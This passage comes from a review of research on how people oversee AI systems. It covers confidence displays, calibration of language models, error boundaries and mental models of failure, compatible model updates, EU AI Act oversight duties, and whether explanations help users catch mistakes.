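Operators can also use confidence displays to judge when to start paying attention. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) put 34 drivers in a simulator, where an automated car drove for 20 minutes on a motorway at 70 miles an hour. The drivers did a visual search task on a tablet while fog of varying thickness came and went. For one group, the instrument panel showed a beating heart whose rate rose from 50 beats a minute in clear weather to 140 in the thickest fog. At the end, seven seconds before the car would hit a stopped vehicle, it signalled the driver to take over.

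Drivers with the heart display took over more safely. At their closest, they were on average 2.77 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.64 seconds for drivers without it (*p* = 0.03), and they swerved less sharply. They did not take over significantly faster (2.09 seconds against 2.36), so the display's benefit probably came from better awareness of the surrounding traffic. They had answered more questions correctly when the experimenters froze the simulation earlier in the drive. When the fog thickened before the takeover, they shifted about a fifth of their looking time from the tablet to the road, while the other drivers, who could see the same fog, did not change where they looked.

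Drivers also spent about 12 per cent of the time before the takeover looking at the display, reported more effort, and particularly disliked having to keep checking it. They solved fewer search problems than the other group even when the weather was clear. The results were more encouraging in an earlier simulator test by Helldin and colleagues, where drivers who saw the car's uncertainty as a row of bars could look away from the road for longer and still took over faster.

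Kunze and colleagues gave drivers an almost perfect warning, because the displayed heart rate followed visibility exactly and the car failed when the rate was highest. Drivers might do worse than with no display if the car failed while the displayed heart rate was low. The experiment gives some reassurance, since drivers trusted the car no more than the group without the display did when the display showed little uncertainty. But each driver experienced only one failure, always in thick fog, so the experiment could not test what happens when a system fails while the display shows high confidence.

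### Calibrated confidence in AI models

A language model has no fog gauge, but its developers can use the probabilities it computes for possible answers, or ask it to state a percentage. Such a figure is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right:

P(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 100 with 60 per cent. It is calibrated if 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are right. If only 70 of the answers at 90 per cent are right, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that confidence level.

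Calibration alone does not make a confidence figure useful. A model that is right 75 per cent of the time and attaches "75 per cent" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the figure does not help users decide which answers to check. Even a calibrated and informative model is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high. A user who checks only the answers at 60 per cent can find up to 40 errors but will miss the 10 among the answers at 90 per cent. If the model is overconfident, as in the example, the user will miss 30.

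Early evidence showed that language models conveyed uncertainty poorly. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that models were reluctant to express doubt and that, when models were asked to state their confidence, an average of 47 per cent of their confident answers were wrong. They traced much of this to training on human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers, because the raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty. A model can also mislead people without claiming certainty, because users take an unqualified statement as a confident one, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out.

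*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, still describes deployed models as rarely hedging unprompted and as strongly overconfident when asked for their confidence. It cites only one source for this, so it is weak evidence about the newest models. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a more recent test of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, in which the models had to work out which puzzle piece a partner's instruction referred to. When asked to state a probability for each piece, the models gave figures that were better calibrated than their raw internal probabilities, especially when the instructions were vague. But they rarely told their partner they were uncertain or asked for clarification.

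The test suggests that a model can contain fairly useful information about its own errors that its answers don't express. It is less clear whether that information is good enough to show to people. In an exploratory study with 210 people, the same researchers found that hedged answers changed both how confident people thought the AI was and what they decided. Hedging helped only when it appeared in the right cases, and it could do more harm than good when the model's own stated uncertainty determined where it went. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (2025) argues that researchers across the field evaluate uncertainty methods with measures that have little to do with how much the methods help users.

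Confidence is harder to display for long answers, because each claim may have a different chance of being right. If an answer contains ten independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent. A single confidence figure for the whole answer does not show which claims to check, but a separate figure for each claim gives the user much more to read.

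### How people respond when a model expresses doubt

Research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are, and that they judged accuracy better when answers included phrases expressing uncertainty (UC Irvine, 2025). Admitting doubt might also make a system seem more honest and so lead people to rely on it more. Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But…* with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and were more accurate, although they still accepted some of the wrong answers.

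A model's stated certainty can have little effect on people's confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The difference was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001) but only a quarter of a point. People were also nearly as confident when the AI's advice was wrong (5.7) as when it was right (5.8). Explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict did not change their confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI.

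Even users who take in a warning may not know what to do next. In *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) compared people who saw only an AI system's recommendations with people who also saw its uncertainty. Showing the uncertainty improved neither the joint performance of people and AI nor people's mental model of the system. A further group also received guidance about what people and the AI were each good at. This group was significantly better at relying on their own judgement when that was right, and joint performance improved somewhat.

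Unlike the guidance, a confidence figure such as "60 per cent" does not help an operator judge whether a person would do better in that kind of case. Bartlett and McCarley's participants had to make this judgement for every image. Schäfer and colleagues' result suggests that operators need a mental model of both human and system strengths to make good use of the system's uncertainty estimates.

### Feedback about the operator's own trust

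A system could also monitor how the operator relies on it and warn them when that reliance looks wrong. Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, argued that researchers had concentrated on continuous transparency and paid little attention to detecting misplaced trust. They proposed a method that detects it from people's behaviour and then tries to correct it. This would spare operators from constantly watching another display, which Kunze and colleagues' drivers had to do.

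*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), from the University of Western Australia, tested feedback of this kind in the vehicle task. Each participant used both a simpler and a more transparent display, and one group also received feedback on their trust. When their trust was inappropriate, they saw a message advising them to take their time and check the displayed information carefully. The more transparent display improved accuracy, decision times, workload, trust and usability. The feedback did not improve accuracy, and combining it with the more transparent display worked no better than that display alone.

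The message was to check more carefully, with no explanation of what to look for. Someone who had overlooked a missing rain symbol would need to know that the Recommender sometimes leaves conditions out. The message might work better for people who know how to find an error but have stopped looking, such as experienced operators of a reliable system. The system would also need to detect when their trust was misplaced. Researchers can do this in an experiment because they know which recommendations are wrong, but a workplace system that could identify its wrong recommendations would usually do better to correct them.

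## Learning where an AI system fails

In the vehicle task, a student who knew that the Recommender sometimes ignores rain could accept its advice on dry missions and study the map on rainy ones. That student would have an accurate mental model of failure, which at its simplest is a rule for when to trust the system and when to check it.

Operators without such a rule may check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred, for example, to use what they understood of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for undeserved points.

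### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave this kind of knowledge a formal definition. They call the line between the cases an AI system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. For a case *x* and the system's output *h*(*x*), the boundary is a function:

*f*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = true if the output is right, false if it is wrong

The user's mental model is another function, *m*(*x′*), which is true for the cases the user trusts the system to get right. *x′* is the part of the case that the user can see, which may differ from what the system uses. A doctor may know that a patient isn't taking the prescribed medicine, while the system may have test results the doctor hasn't read. If the failures depend on something the user can't see, *m* can't match *f* exactly, however much the user studies the system.

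A boundary is simple if a short rule describes it. For example, a system that predicts hospital readmissions might always fail for young patients with low blood pressure and never for anyone else. If it also failed for old patients with high blood pressure, the doctor would have to remember two rules. A boundary is random to the extent that the rule has exceptions, for example if the system were right about 10 per cent of those young patients. Some randomness comes from features the user can't see, and some arises because developers accept errors on borderline cases to keep a model general, or because nobody could predict the outcome from the available data.

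An AI whose errors are easy to recognise can be more useful than one that is a few points more accurate. Suppose an AI is right in 85 of 100 cases and always fails on the other 15, which are all of one recognisable kind. A user who knows this and can solve 70 per cent of those 15 alone brings the team to 95.5 per cent (85 + 15 × 0.7). Another AI is right in 90 cases, but its errors follow no pattern, so a user who accepts all its answers stays at 90 per cent. The less accurate AI gives the better result as long as the user can solve more than a third of the cases it gets wrong.

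Most of this advantage disappears if the user's rule is slightly wrong. If the rule covers only half of the failing kind, the team gets 90.25 per cent right (85 + 7.5 × 0.7). If the rule is too broad and also covers 15 cases that the AI would have got right, and the user solves 70 per cent of those, the team gets 91 per cent (70 + 30 × 0.7). A user who has no rule and accepts everything gets 85 per cent.

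### Learning from results

Bansal and colleagues tested whether people can learn from experience where an AI system fails. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The workers had no way to learn the task. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore earned money on average only when Marvin had more than an 80 per cent chance of being right. The workers saw the result after every choice.

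In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle, whatever its colour. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those. She then lost money on small blue circles, which confused her at first, and learned to override Marvin on those too. She worked out that colour was irrelevant only after another mistake on a small red circle. Most of her mistakes came in about the first 45 rounds.

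Workers earned more when one condition described the boundary around the objects on which Marvin failed (such as "red and square") than when they needed two ("red and square, or small and circular"). They earned less as the number of visible features grew. Randomness lowered performance most when it affected both sides of the boundary. When Marvin failed only on objects inside the boundary, the share of workers who made the best choice rose to 100 per cent over time, even if Marvin got 15 or 30 per cent of those objects right. When Marvin failed on 85 per cent of objects inside the boundary and 15 per cent of those outside it, the share stayed near 50 per cent.

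The payoffs may explain part of that failure. When Marvin also made errors on objects outside the marked kind, accepting one of them earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) instead of 4, so workers had much less to gain from trusting Marvin in the right places. The results also somewhat overstate how well workers learned, because Bansal and colleagues removed the worst-performing quarter from the analysis to exclude people who weren't trying.

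The game made learning easy because players saw the right answer at once and a mistake cost them only 16 cents. A doctor has to wait weeks to find out whether a patient is readmitted. If the doctor puts the patient in a programme that prevents readmission, nobody ever finds out whether the prediction was right. Learning this way also depends on the failures that the operator is there to prevent.

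People also start with expectations that make it harder to learn where an AI fails. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of another person or an AI. Without feedback, they thought the AI would get 3.0 more questions right than they had, compared with 0.8 more for another person. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic, in effect assuming that it had no particular weak spot.

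Participants who saw the true scores corrected their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, then changed little. After 16 sets, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than a person whose performance was similar. Feedback about scores seems to correct people's estimates of a system's overall performance fairly quickly, but operators can't tell from an overall estimate which cases to check.

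### Written descriptions of failures

Developers often know about failures that they can't easily repair. Fixing one may cause others, and the necessary training data can be expensive. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, 2023) proposed telling users about such failures in "behaviour descriptions", short statements of how a system performs on a particular kind of case. They wanted these to be simple, to cover only common or serious failures, and to give users something they could act on.

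The experimenters tested the idea with 225 people on three tasks. Each person labelled 30 items alone, with an AI, or with an AI and descriptions of its performance. The experimenters scripted the AI's answers so that it was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the five items of one difficult kind, and one of the five items of another. When a difficult item came up, people in the description group saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

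| Task | Items the AI usually got wrong | Gain in accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with working alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | 6 to 22 points |
| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Naming birds | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker | 0 to 16 points |

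People with descriptions did not do significantly better overall than people who had only the AI in any of the tasks, so the AI itself may account for part of these gains. The best evidence that the descriptions help comes from the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart on their own but did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answers. Those who also saw the descriptions did not show this drop.

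The satellite task left little room for improvement, because people working alone were already right about 90 per cent of the time. With the hotel reviews, the descriptions helped because people followed the AI more on ordinary items. They did not significantly improve accuracy on the difficult items. People judging the reviews alone were right only 56 per cent of the time, so those who knew that the AI was probably wrong were apparently still unsure what to do. They could have reversed its answer, because a review is either genuine or fake. When an AI is right 20 per cent of the time, the opposite answer is right 80 per cent of the time. A description that explained this might have worked better.

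The experiment did not test a full mental model of failure, because each description appeared beside the item it applied to, and nobody had to remember a rule or recognise a case that fell under it. The descriptions worked like the graded alarms in the previous section. One participant who saw no descriptions worked out a broader rule: the AI was good at the main class of bird but might get the subclass wrong. That rule covers the wrens and the woodpeckers, and perhaps other species that no description mentioned.

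### Training on selected examples

Training can also use cases chosen to show where the system fails. This kind of onboarding shows users rare failures that they would seldom see through experience alone. If a system fails in a particular way once in every 100 cases, a user who works through 100 cases has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing that failure, but a trainer could show ten instances of it in a few minutes.

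Mozannar and others developed a method that finds groups of similar cases around a model's failures and uses them to teach people how the model behaves. As Cabrera and colleagues point out, such training can cover failures that developers have not identified and described. But learners have to work out the rule themselves and may get it wrong, as the worker did with the small red circle. Contrasting examples should help. Seeing Marvin get a large red circle right shows the learner that size matters, and seeing it get a small blue circle wrong shows that colour doesn't.

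*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a study for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in which the training included contrasting examples. Participants played a small custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II and could choose when to use an AI helper. The researchers had deliberately made the helper fail in certain situations, where it stopped attacking and just walked towards the enemy. For example, it did this when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player's side had an odd number of soldiers. The helper performed poorly in about a third of the rounds.

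Participants then studied recordings of the helper's play, with explanations of what had led to each action. An experimenter guided them through the recordings and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them. Afterwards, participants understood better when the helper would fail, and they scored higher. They switched it off at the right moments, and many also placed their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter, which kept the helper from failing.

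Druce and colleagues' summary of the study does not give the number of participants. Everyone used the helper before receiving the explanations, so practice may also have contributed to the improvement, although the researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. Planted failures are also unusually easy to teach because the researchers know the exact rule behind each one.

Even so, wrong mental models were hard to correct. Some participants saw a few failures, decided that the AI was terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many described the helper as if it were a person, saying, for instance, that it was scared of big enemies. Some credited it with elaborate goals and tactics even when its behaviour was simple, such as attacking the nearest enemy.

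An earlier part of the project shows that there may be no clear boundary between where a system works and where it fails that operators could usefully be taught. Druce and colleagues trained an AI to play the Atari game *Amidar*, where it seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. When they removed the enemies or moved the player to another part of the board, its score collapsed. The AI had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general policy for avoiding enemies. Anyone who had watched it play would have credited it with a skill it lacked, and could not have predicted which small change would make it fail.

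### When an update moves the boundary

An operator's correct mental model of a system can become wrong as soon as the developer replaces the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that a 95 per cent accurate system is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor continues to trust it for those patients.

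An update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team much less accurate. In the earlier calculation, the AI was 85 per cent accurate, the user worked alone on the 15 cases in 100 that it got wrong, and the team reached 95.5 per cent. Suppose an update raises the AI's accuracy to 90 per cent. It now gets those 15 cases right but fails on 10 of a different kind. A user who follows the old rule accepts all 10 errors and still works alone on the 15 cases, solving only 70 per cent of them. The team's accuracy falls by 10 points to 85.5 per cent (75 + 15 × 0.7), although the AI's rose by 5.

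Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score:

*C* = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

A score of 1 means that the update adds no new errors. The update in the example scores 75 ÷ 85, or about 0.88, so an update can score fairly high and still be harmful if the new errors fall where the user has stopped checking.

In a test of updates, the accuracy of the AI system in the Marvin game rose from 80 to 85 per cent halfway through 150 rounds. When the new version failed only on some of the objects the old one had failed on, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares, workers earned more than they would have with no update. When it failed on new kinds of object, they earned less than workers who had kept the old, less accurate version, because they had to learn again which objects it got wrong.

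Ordinary retraining often produces incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained two types of model to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set made every model better at its task, but compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means that the new model fails on 60 per cent of the cases that the old one got right.

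Their remedy is to change what the training process penalises. Training normally minimises a loss *L*, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. They add a second term:

*L*c = *L* + *λD*

*D* is the same loss but counts only the cases that the old version got right, so training penalizes new errors more than old ones. The developer sets *λ* according to how much compatibility matters. In the paper's tests, a moderate increase in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, while a high degree of compatibility reduced it more.

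A compatible update protects users from new errors, but they get the full benefit only if they know about it. If the AI in the example had improved to 90 per cent by failing on only 10 of the original 15 cases, a user with the old rule would stay at 95.5 per cent. A user who learned the narrower rule could reach 97 per cent (90 + 10 × 0.7). Cabrera and colleagues suggest sending revised behaviour descriptions with each new version.

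### Generative AI

Failures are harder to sort by type when people can ask a system for almost anything. Marvin's objects had a shape, a colour and a size, but a request to a language model has no such list of features, and the answer may be partly right. AI systems also fail on some tasks people find easy and succeed on some they find hard, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier". A user who judges difficulty by human standards will therefore misjudge which tasks the system can do.

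*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how 577 people respond to an AI tool's errors. Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

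Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more because they are more surprising.

Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the observed rate would have valued a turn with it at 45, 35 or 25 cents. Participants reacted to the errors much less than this calculation would suggest, and were cautious even about the tool that had failed only once. They may have doubted their ability to write a good prompt, since success depended on that too. Average bids measure how much people rely on the tool overall, which can be sensible even if they don't know which diagrams it will get wrong.

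Teaching people how a generative system works does not necessarily help them catch its errors. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant produced its suggestions. The researchers put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

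People who saw the longer video did better on questions about how the assistant worked, but their letters contained more language errors (*p* < 0.05, a medium-sized difference). They also accepted more of the faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

The result needs to be replicated. A pilot with eight people had pointed the other way, and only 42 per cent of the group that saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67 per cent of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this imbalance explained the result, but with 24 people in each group they could easily have missed such an effect.

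Another problem with the longer video was that it explained how the assistant generates and filters suggestions, from which people couldn't tell that two in five would contain a mistake. The mistakes also fell at random, so people couldn't learn when to expect them and could find them only by reading each suggestion. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* reached a compatible conclusion from a large online study, arguing that people need to analyse a system's behaviour as well as understand the underlying technology. In that study, players who won more often had better estimates of their AI partner's abilities.

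### What the EU AI Act requires overseers to know

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, to tell the organisations that use them about some possible failures. Under Article 13, as adopted in 2024, the provider must give these organisations instructions that state the system's purpose and accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe any changes to the system that the provider has already planned.

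Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override the output or stop the system, and to remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

An accuracy figure alone would not show overseers the system's error boundary. The duty to describe foreseeable circumstances comes closer, and a provider could meet part of it with something like a behaviour description. But providers can describe only failures they know about or can foresee, and neither article requires anyone to test whether overseers have learned where the system fails.

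These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reports. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

Organisations that provide or use AI already have a more general duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A course on how language models work might count towards that, but Rismani and colleagues' results give little reason to expect it to help staff catch a model's mistakes.

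## Explanations of single AI outputs

Users who don't know where an AI system tends to fail might still catch a mistake if they could see why it gave a particular answer. Designers hope that users will notice a wrong answer when its explanation is strange. Most research on this idea studies AI advice, as in the vehicle task.

### Four kinds of explanation

In an invented example, a loan officer reviews an AI system's recommendations. One applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, but somebody typed 300 into the form, and the system recommends refusing the loan. The officer might see any of these explanations.

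| Kind | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Highlighted features | The income box in dark red, as the item that counted most against the applicant |
| Similar examples | Three earlier applicants with incomes near 300 who failed to repay |
| Contrast with another answer | "With an income of 1,400, the recommendation would be to approve" |
| Written reasons | "The applicant's income is too low to cover the monthly payments" |

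Software can produce highlights for almost any model by estimating how much each item contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP are two common methods for this. Software can also produce a contrast by searching for the smallest change to the application that would reverse the recommendation.

Any of the four could help the officer find the typing error, but only if several conditions are met. The officer has to read the explanation. It has to reflect what drove the output, because a highlight on the applicant's age would send the officer to the wrong box. It has to reveal the mistake, as it does here if an income of 300 looks odd. Then the officer has to open the payslip and overrule the system. Suppose the explanations are all accurate, officers read half of them, half of those they read reveal the mistake, and officers act on 80 per cent of the mistakes they see. They would catch 20 per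 cent of all mistakes (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8).

A wrong weight is harder to spot than a typing error. Suppose the form is correct but the system gives short credit histories twice the weight they deserve. The system highlights the credit history and mentions it in the written reason. Both seem sensible because a short credit history is a real reason for caution, and the officer cannot tell from either that the weight is wrong.

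### More agreement, right or wrong

Early experiments looked encouraging because people did better with an AI that explained its answers than alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people, and would have done better still without them. People could have improved simply by agreeing with it more often.

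They therefore chose tasks at which people and AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. Others answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, given as highlighted phrases for the reviews and as a short written argument for the logic questions. Some explanations also gave reasons for the AI's second choice.

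On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. When they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, which was also better than the AI alone. When they saw highlighted phrases as well, they were right 88 per cent of the time. On all three tasks, adding explanations brought no significant improvement over showing the AI's recommendation and confidence, even when a person had chosen the phrases to highlight.

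On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The averages did not show these opposite effects. The explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI, much as the fuller display did for the students in the vehicle experiments.

For the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had correctly judged the reviews that the AI got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught people to rely on the AI less. An explanation may therefore be less persuasive when people can already recognise the error. The experiment also compared explanations with a demanding alternative, a confidence figure that the researchers had calibrated. Explanations added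 little to that figure, which leaves open what they would add to a recommendation alone.

### Making people think first

People may follow bad advice because they never think about the explanation that comes with it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to change this with cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression.

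The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each, along with a replacement that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for the reduction in carbohydrate and the similarity in flavour. Some participants saw this information immediately, in some cases with the AI's confidence. In the three forcing designs, participants had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, or press a button to see it.

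| Choice of ingredient | No AI | AI and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so they probably made more mistakes on meals where the AI was right. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no evidence that deciding first works better than a delay.

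The AI's mistakes were also hard to see. For example, when it overlooked the rice on a plate, the only sign was that its list did not include rice, like the missing rain symbol in the vehicle task. The carbohydrate and flavour figures described the replacements and did not show that the AI had missed anything.

The evidence that people disliked cognitive forcing is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was statistically significant. The stronger evidence is that people who gave lower ratings for trust and preference tended to do better when the AI was wrong. This correlation may mean that the effort that improved their answers was unpleasant, but people who notice an AI's mistakes also have a good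 reason to like it less.

Forcing people to think, known as cognitive forcing, may help some more than others. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy mental effort got both the ingredient and the replacement right 11 per cent of the time with cognitive forcing, compared with 2 per cent without it. Among the other participants, the rise from 3 to 6 per cent was not significant.

### When checking is worth the effort

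Checking an explanation may take as much effort as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh this effort against the benefit, often without being aware of it, and that earlier experiments had found no improvement because their explanations saved no effort. They put the argument in words, but a simple formula captures much of it. Checking is worthwhile if

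*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *q* the chance that a check catches the mistake, *L* the loss from accepting the mistake and *c* the cost of checking. Suppose the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a check catches 80 per cent of mistakes, and a mistake costs 20. A check is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6. People will skip it if it costs them 3 and do it if it costs them 1. An explanation that lowers the cost from 3 to 1 therefore gets people to check, and one that takes as long to study as the task itself does not.

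The formula also shows how explanations can do harm. If an explanation makes mistakes look so plausible that people catch only 40 per cent of them, a check is worth 0.8, and people will skip it even at a cost of 1. Greater reliability also makes a check worth less, in line with Endsley's conundrum. If the AI is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, a check that catches 80 per cent of mistakes is worth just 0.16. The formula counts only the loss the user feels, so a loan officer who suffers nothing when the bank turns away a good customer has little reason to check refusals, however clear the explanation.

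Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named the right exit 80 per cent of the time, and some groups also saw an explanation that showed the AI's route as a line through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so people could check the answer by following the line.

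In small and medium mazes (10 and 25 squares across), the line made no clear difference to over-reliance. In large ones (50 squares across), it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. When directions such as "left, up, right" replaced the line, people accepted more wrong answers, about as many as with no explanation. In an exploratory test, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants followed the AI's wrong answers.

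People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they had more to gain from checking, with each correct maze earning them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In the last experiment, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations for harder mazes and on explanations that were easier to follow.

These results fit the earlier failures, because reading an argument for an answer to a logic question takes about as much thought as working through the question. The mazes were unusually favourable, though, because every wrong answer came with a visibly impossible route. Vasconcelos and colleagues could make checking easy because a careful check was certain to reveal the mistake. The loan officer whose system overrates credit histories has no explanation that can be checked this way.

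### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) generalises this condition, arguing that an explanation helps with a single decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Suppose an AI answers "Ulm" when asked where Albert Einstein was born. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace settles the question. But if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the user still has to read to the end, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Both explanations are highlights, so the kind of explanation does not determine whether it is useful.

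Explanations can make even a poor AI useful if they let people verify its answers. Suppose a person can solve 80 per cent of problems alone and an AI is right only 10 per cent of the time, but the person can tell from its explanations whether each answer is right. The person accepts the 10 correct answers in every 100 and solves 80 per cent of the other 90 problems, reaching 82 per cent overall (10 + 0.8 × 90).

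Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's recommendations. In all five cases where they did, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, recommendations and confidence without explanations had also achieved it. The remarkably clean split is partly a reason for caution, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the studies. They might have judged a borderline explanation verifiable because it had worked.

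Researchers could also test predictions that follow from Fok and Weld's claim. For example, a user might have to find the nearest of three exits, with an AI that draws a route to the one it recommends. Fok and Weld predict that this route won't help, because another exit might be nearer. They predict that routes to all three exits would help, because the user could compare them.

Often an explanation can only show that something is wrong. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. But the diagnosis might still be right for a different reason, so the doctor has to examine the scan from scratch, and the explanation has saved no time. Nobody can fully verify a forecast when the decision is due. A loan officer can compare an applicant's stated income with a payslip, but can't check today whether the applicant will repay in three years.

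Fok and Weld also object to counting every accepted mistake as over-reliance. In the worked example, a person who skips a check that costs 3 makes a sensible choice, even though one accepted answer in ten is wrong. They would judge reliance by whether following the AI had the better expected outcome at the time. This is fairer to the user, but an organisation that employs people to catch rare failures still needs to know how many they miss, and a high number may mean that checking takes too much effort.

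### Reading, chatting and changing one's mind

An explanation can also help people only if they read it, and researchers discovered almost by accident that they rarely do. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. The 283 people in the analysis made a choice, saw the AI's prediction, and made a final choice. Most also saw an explanation in the form of highlights, a bar chart or text.

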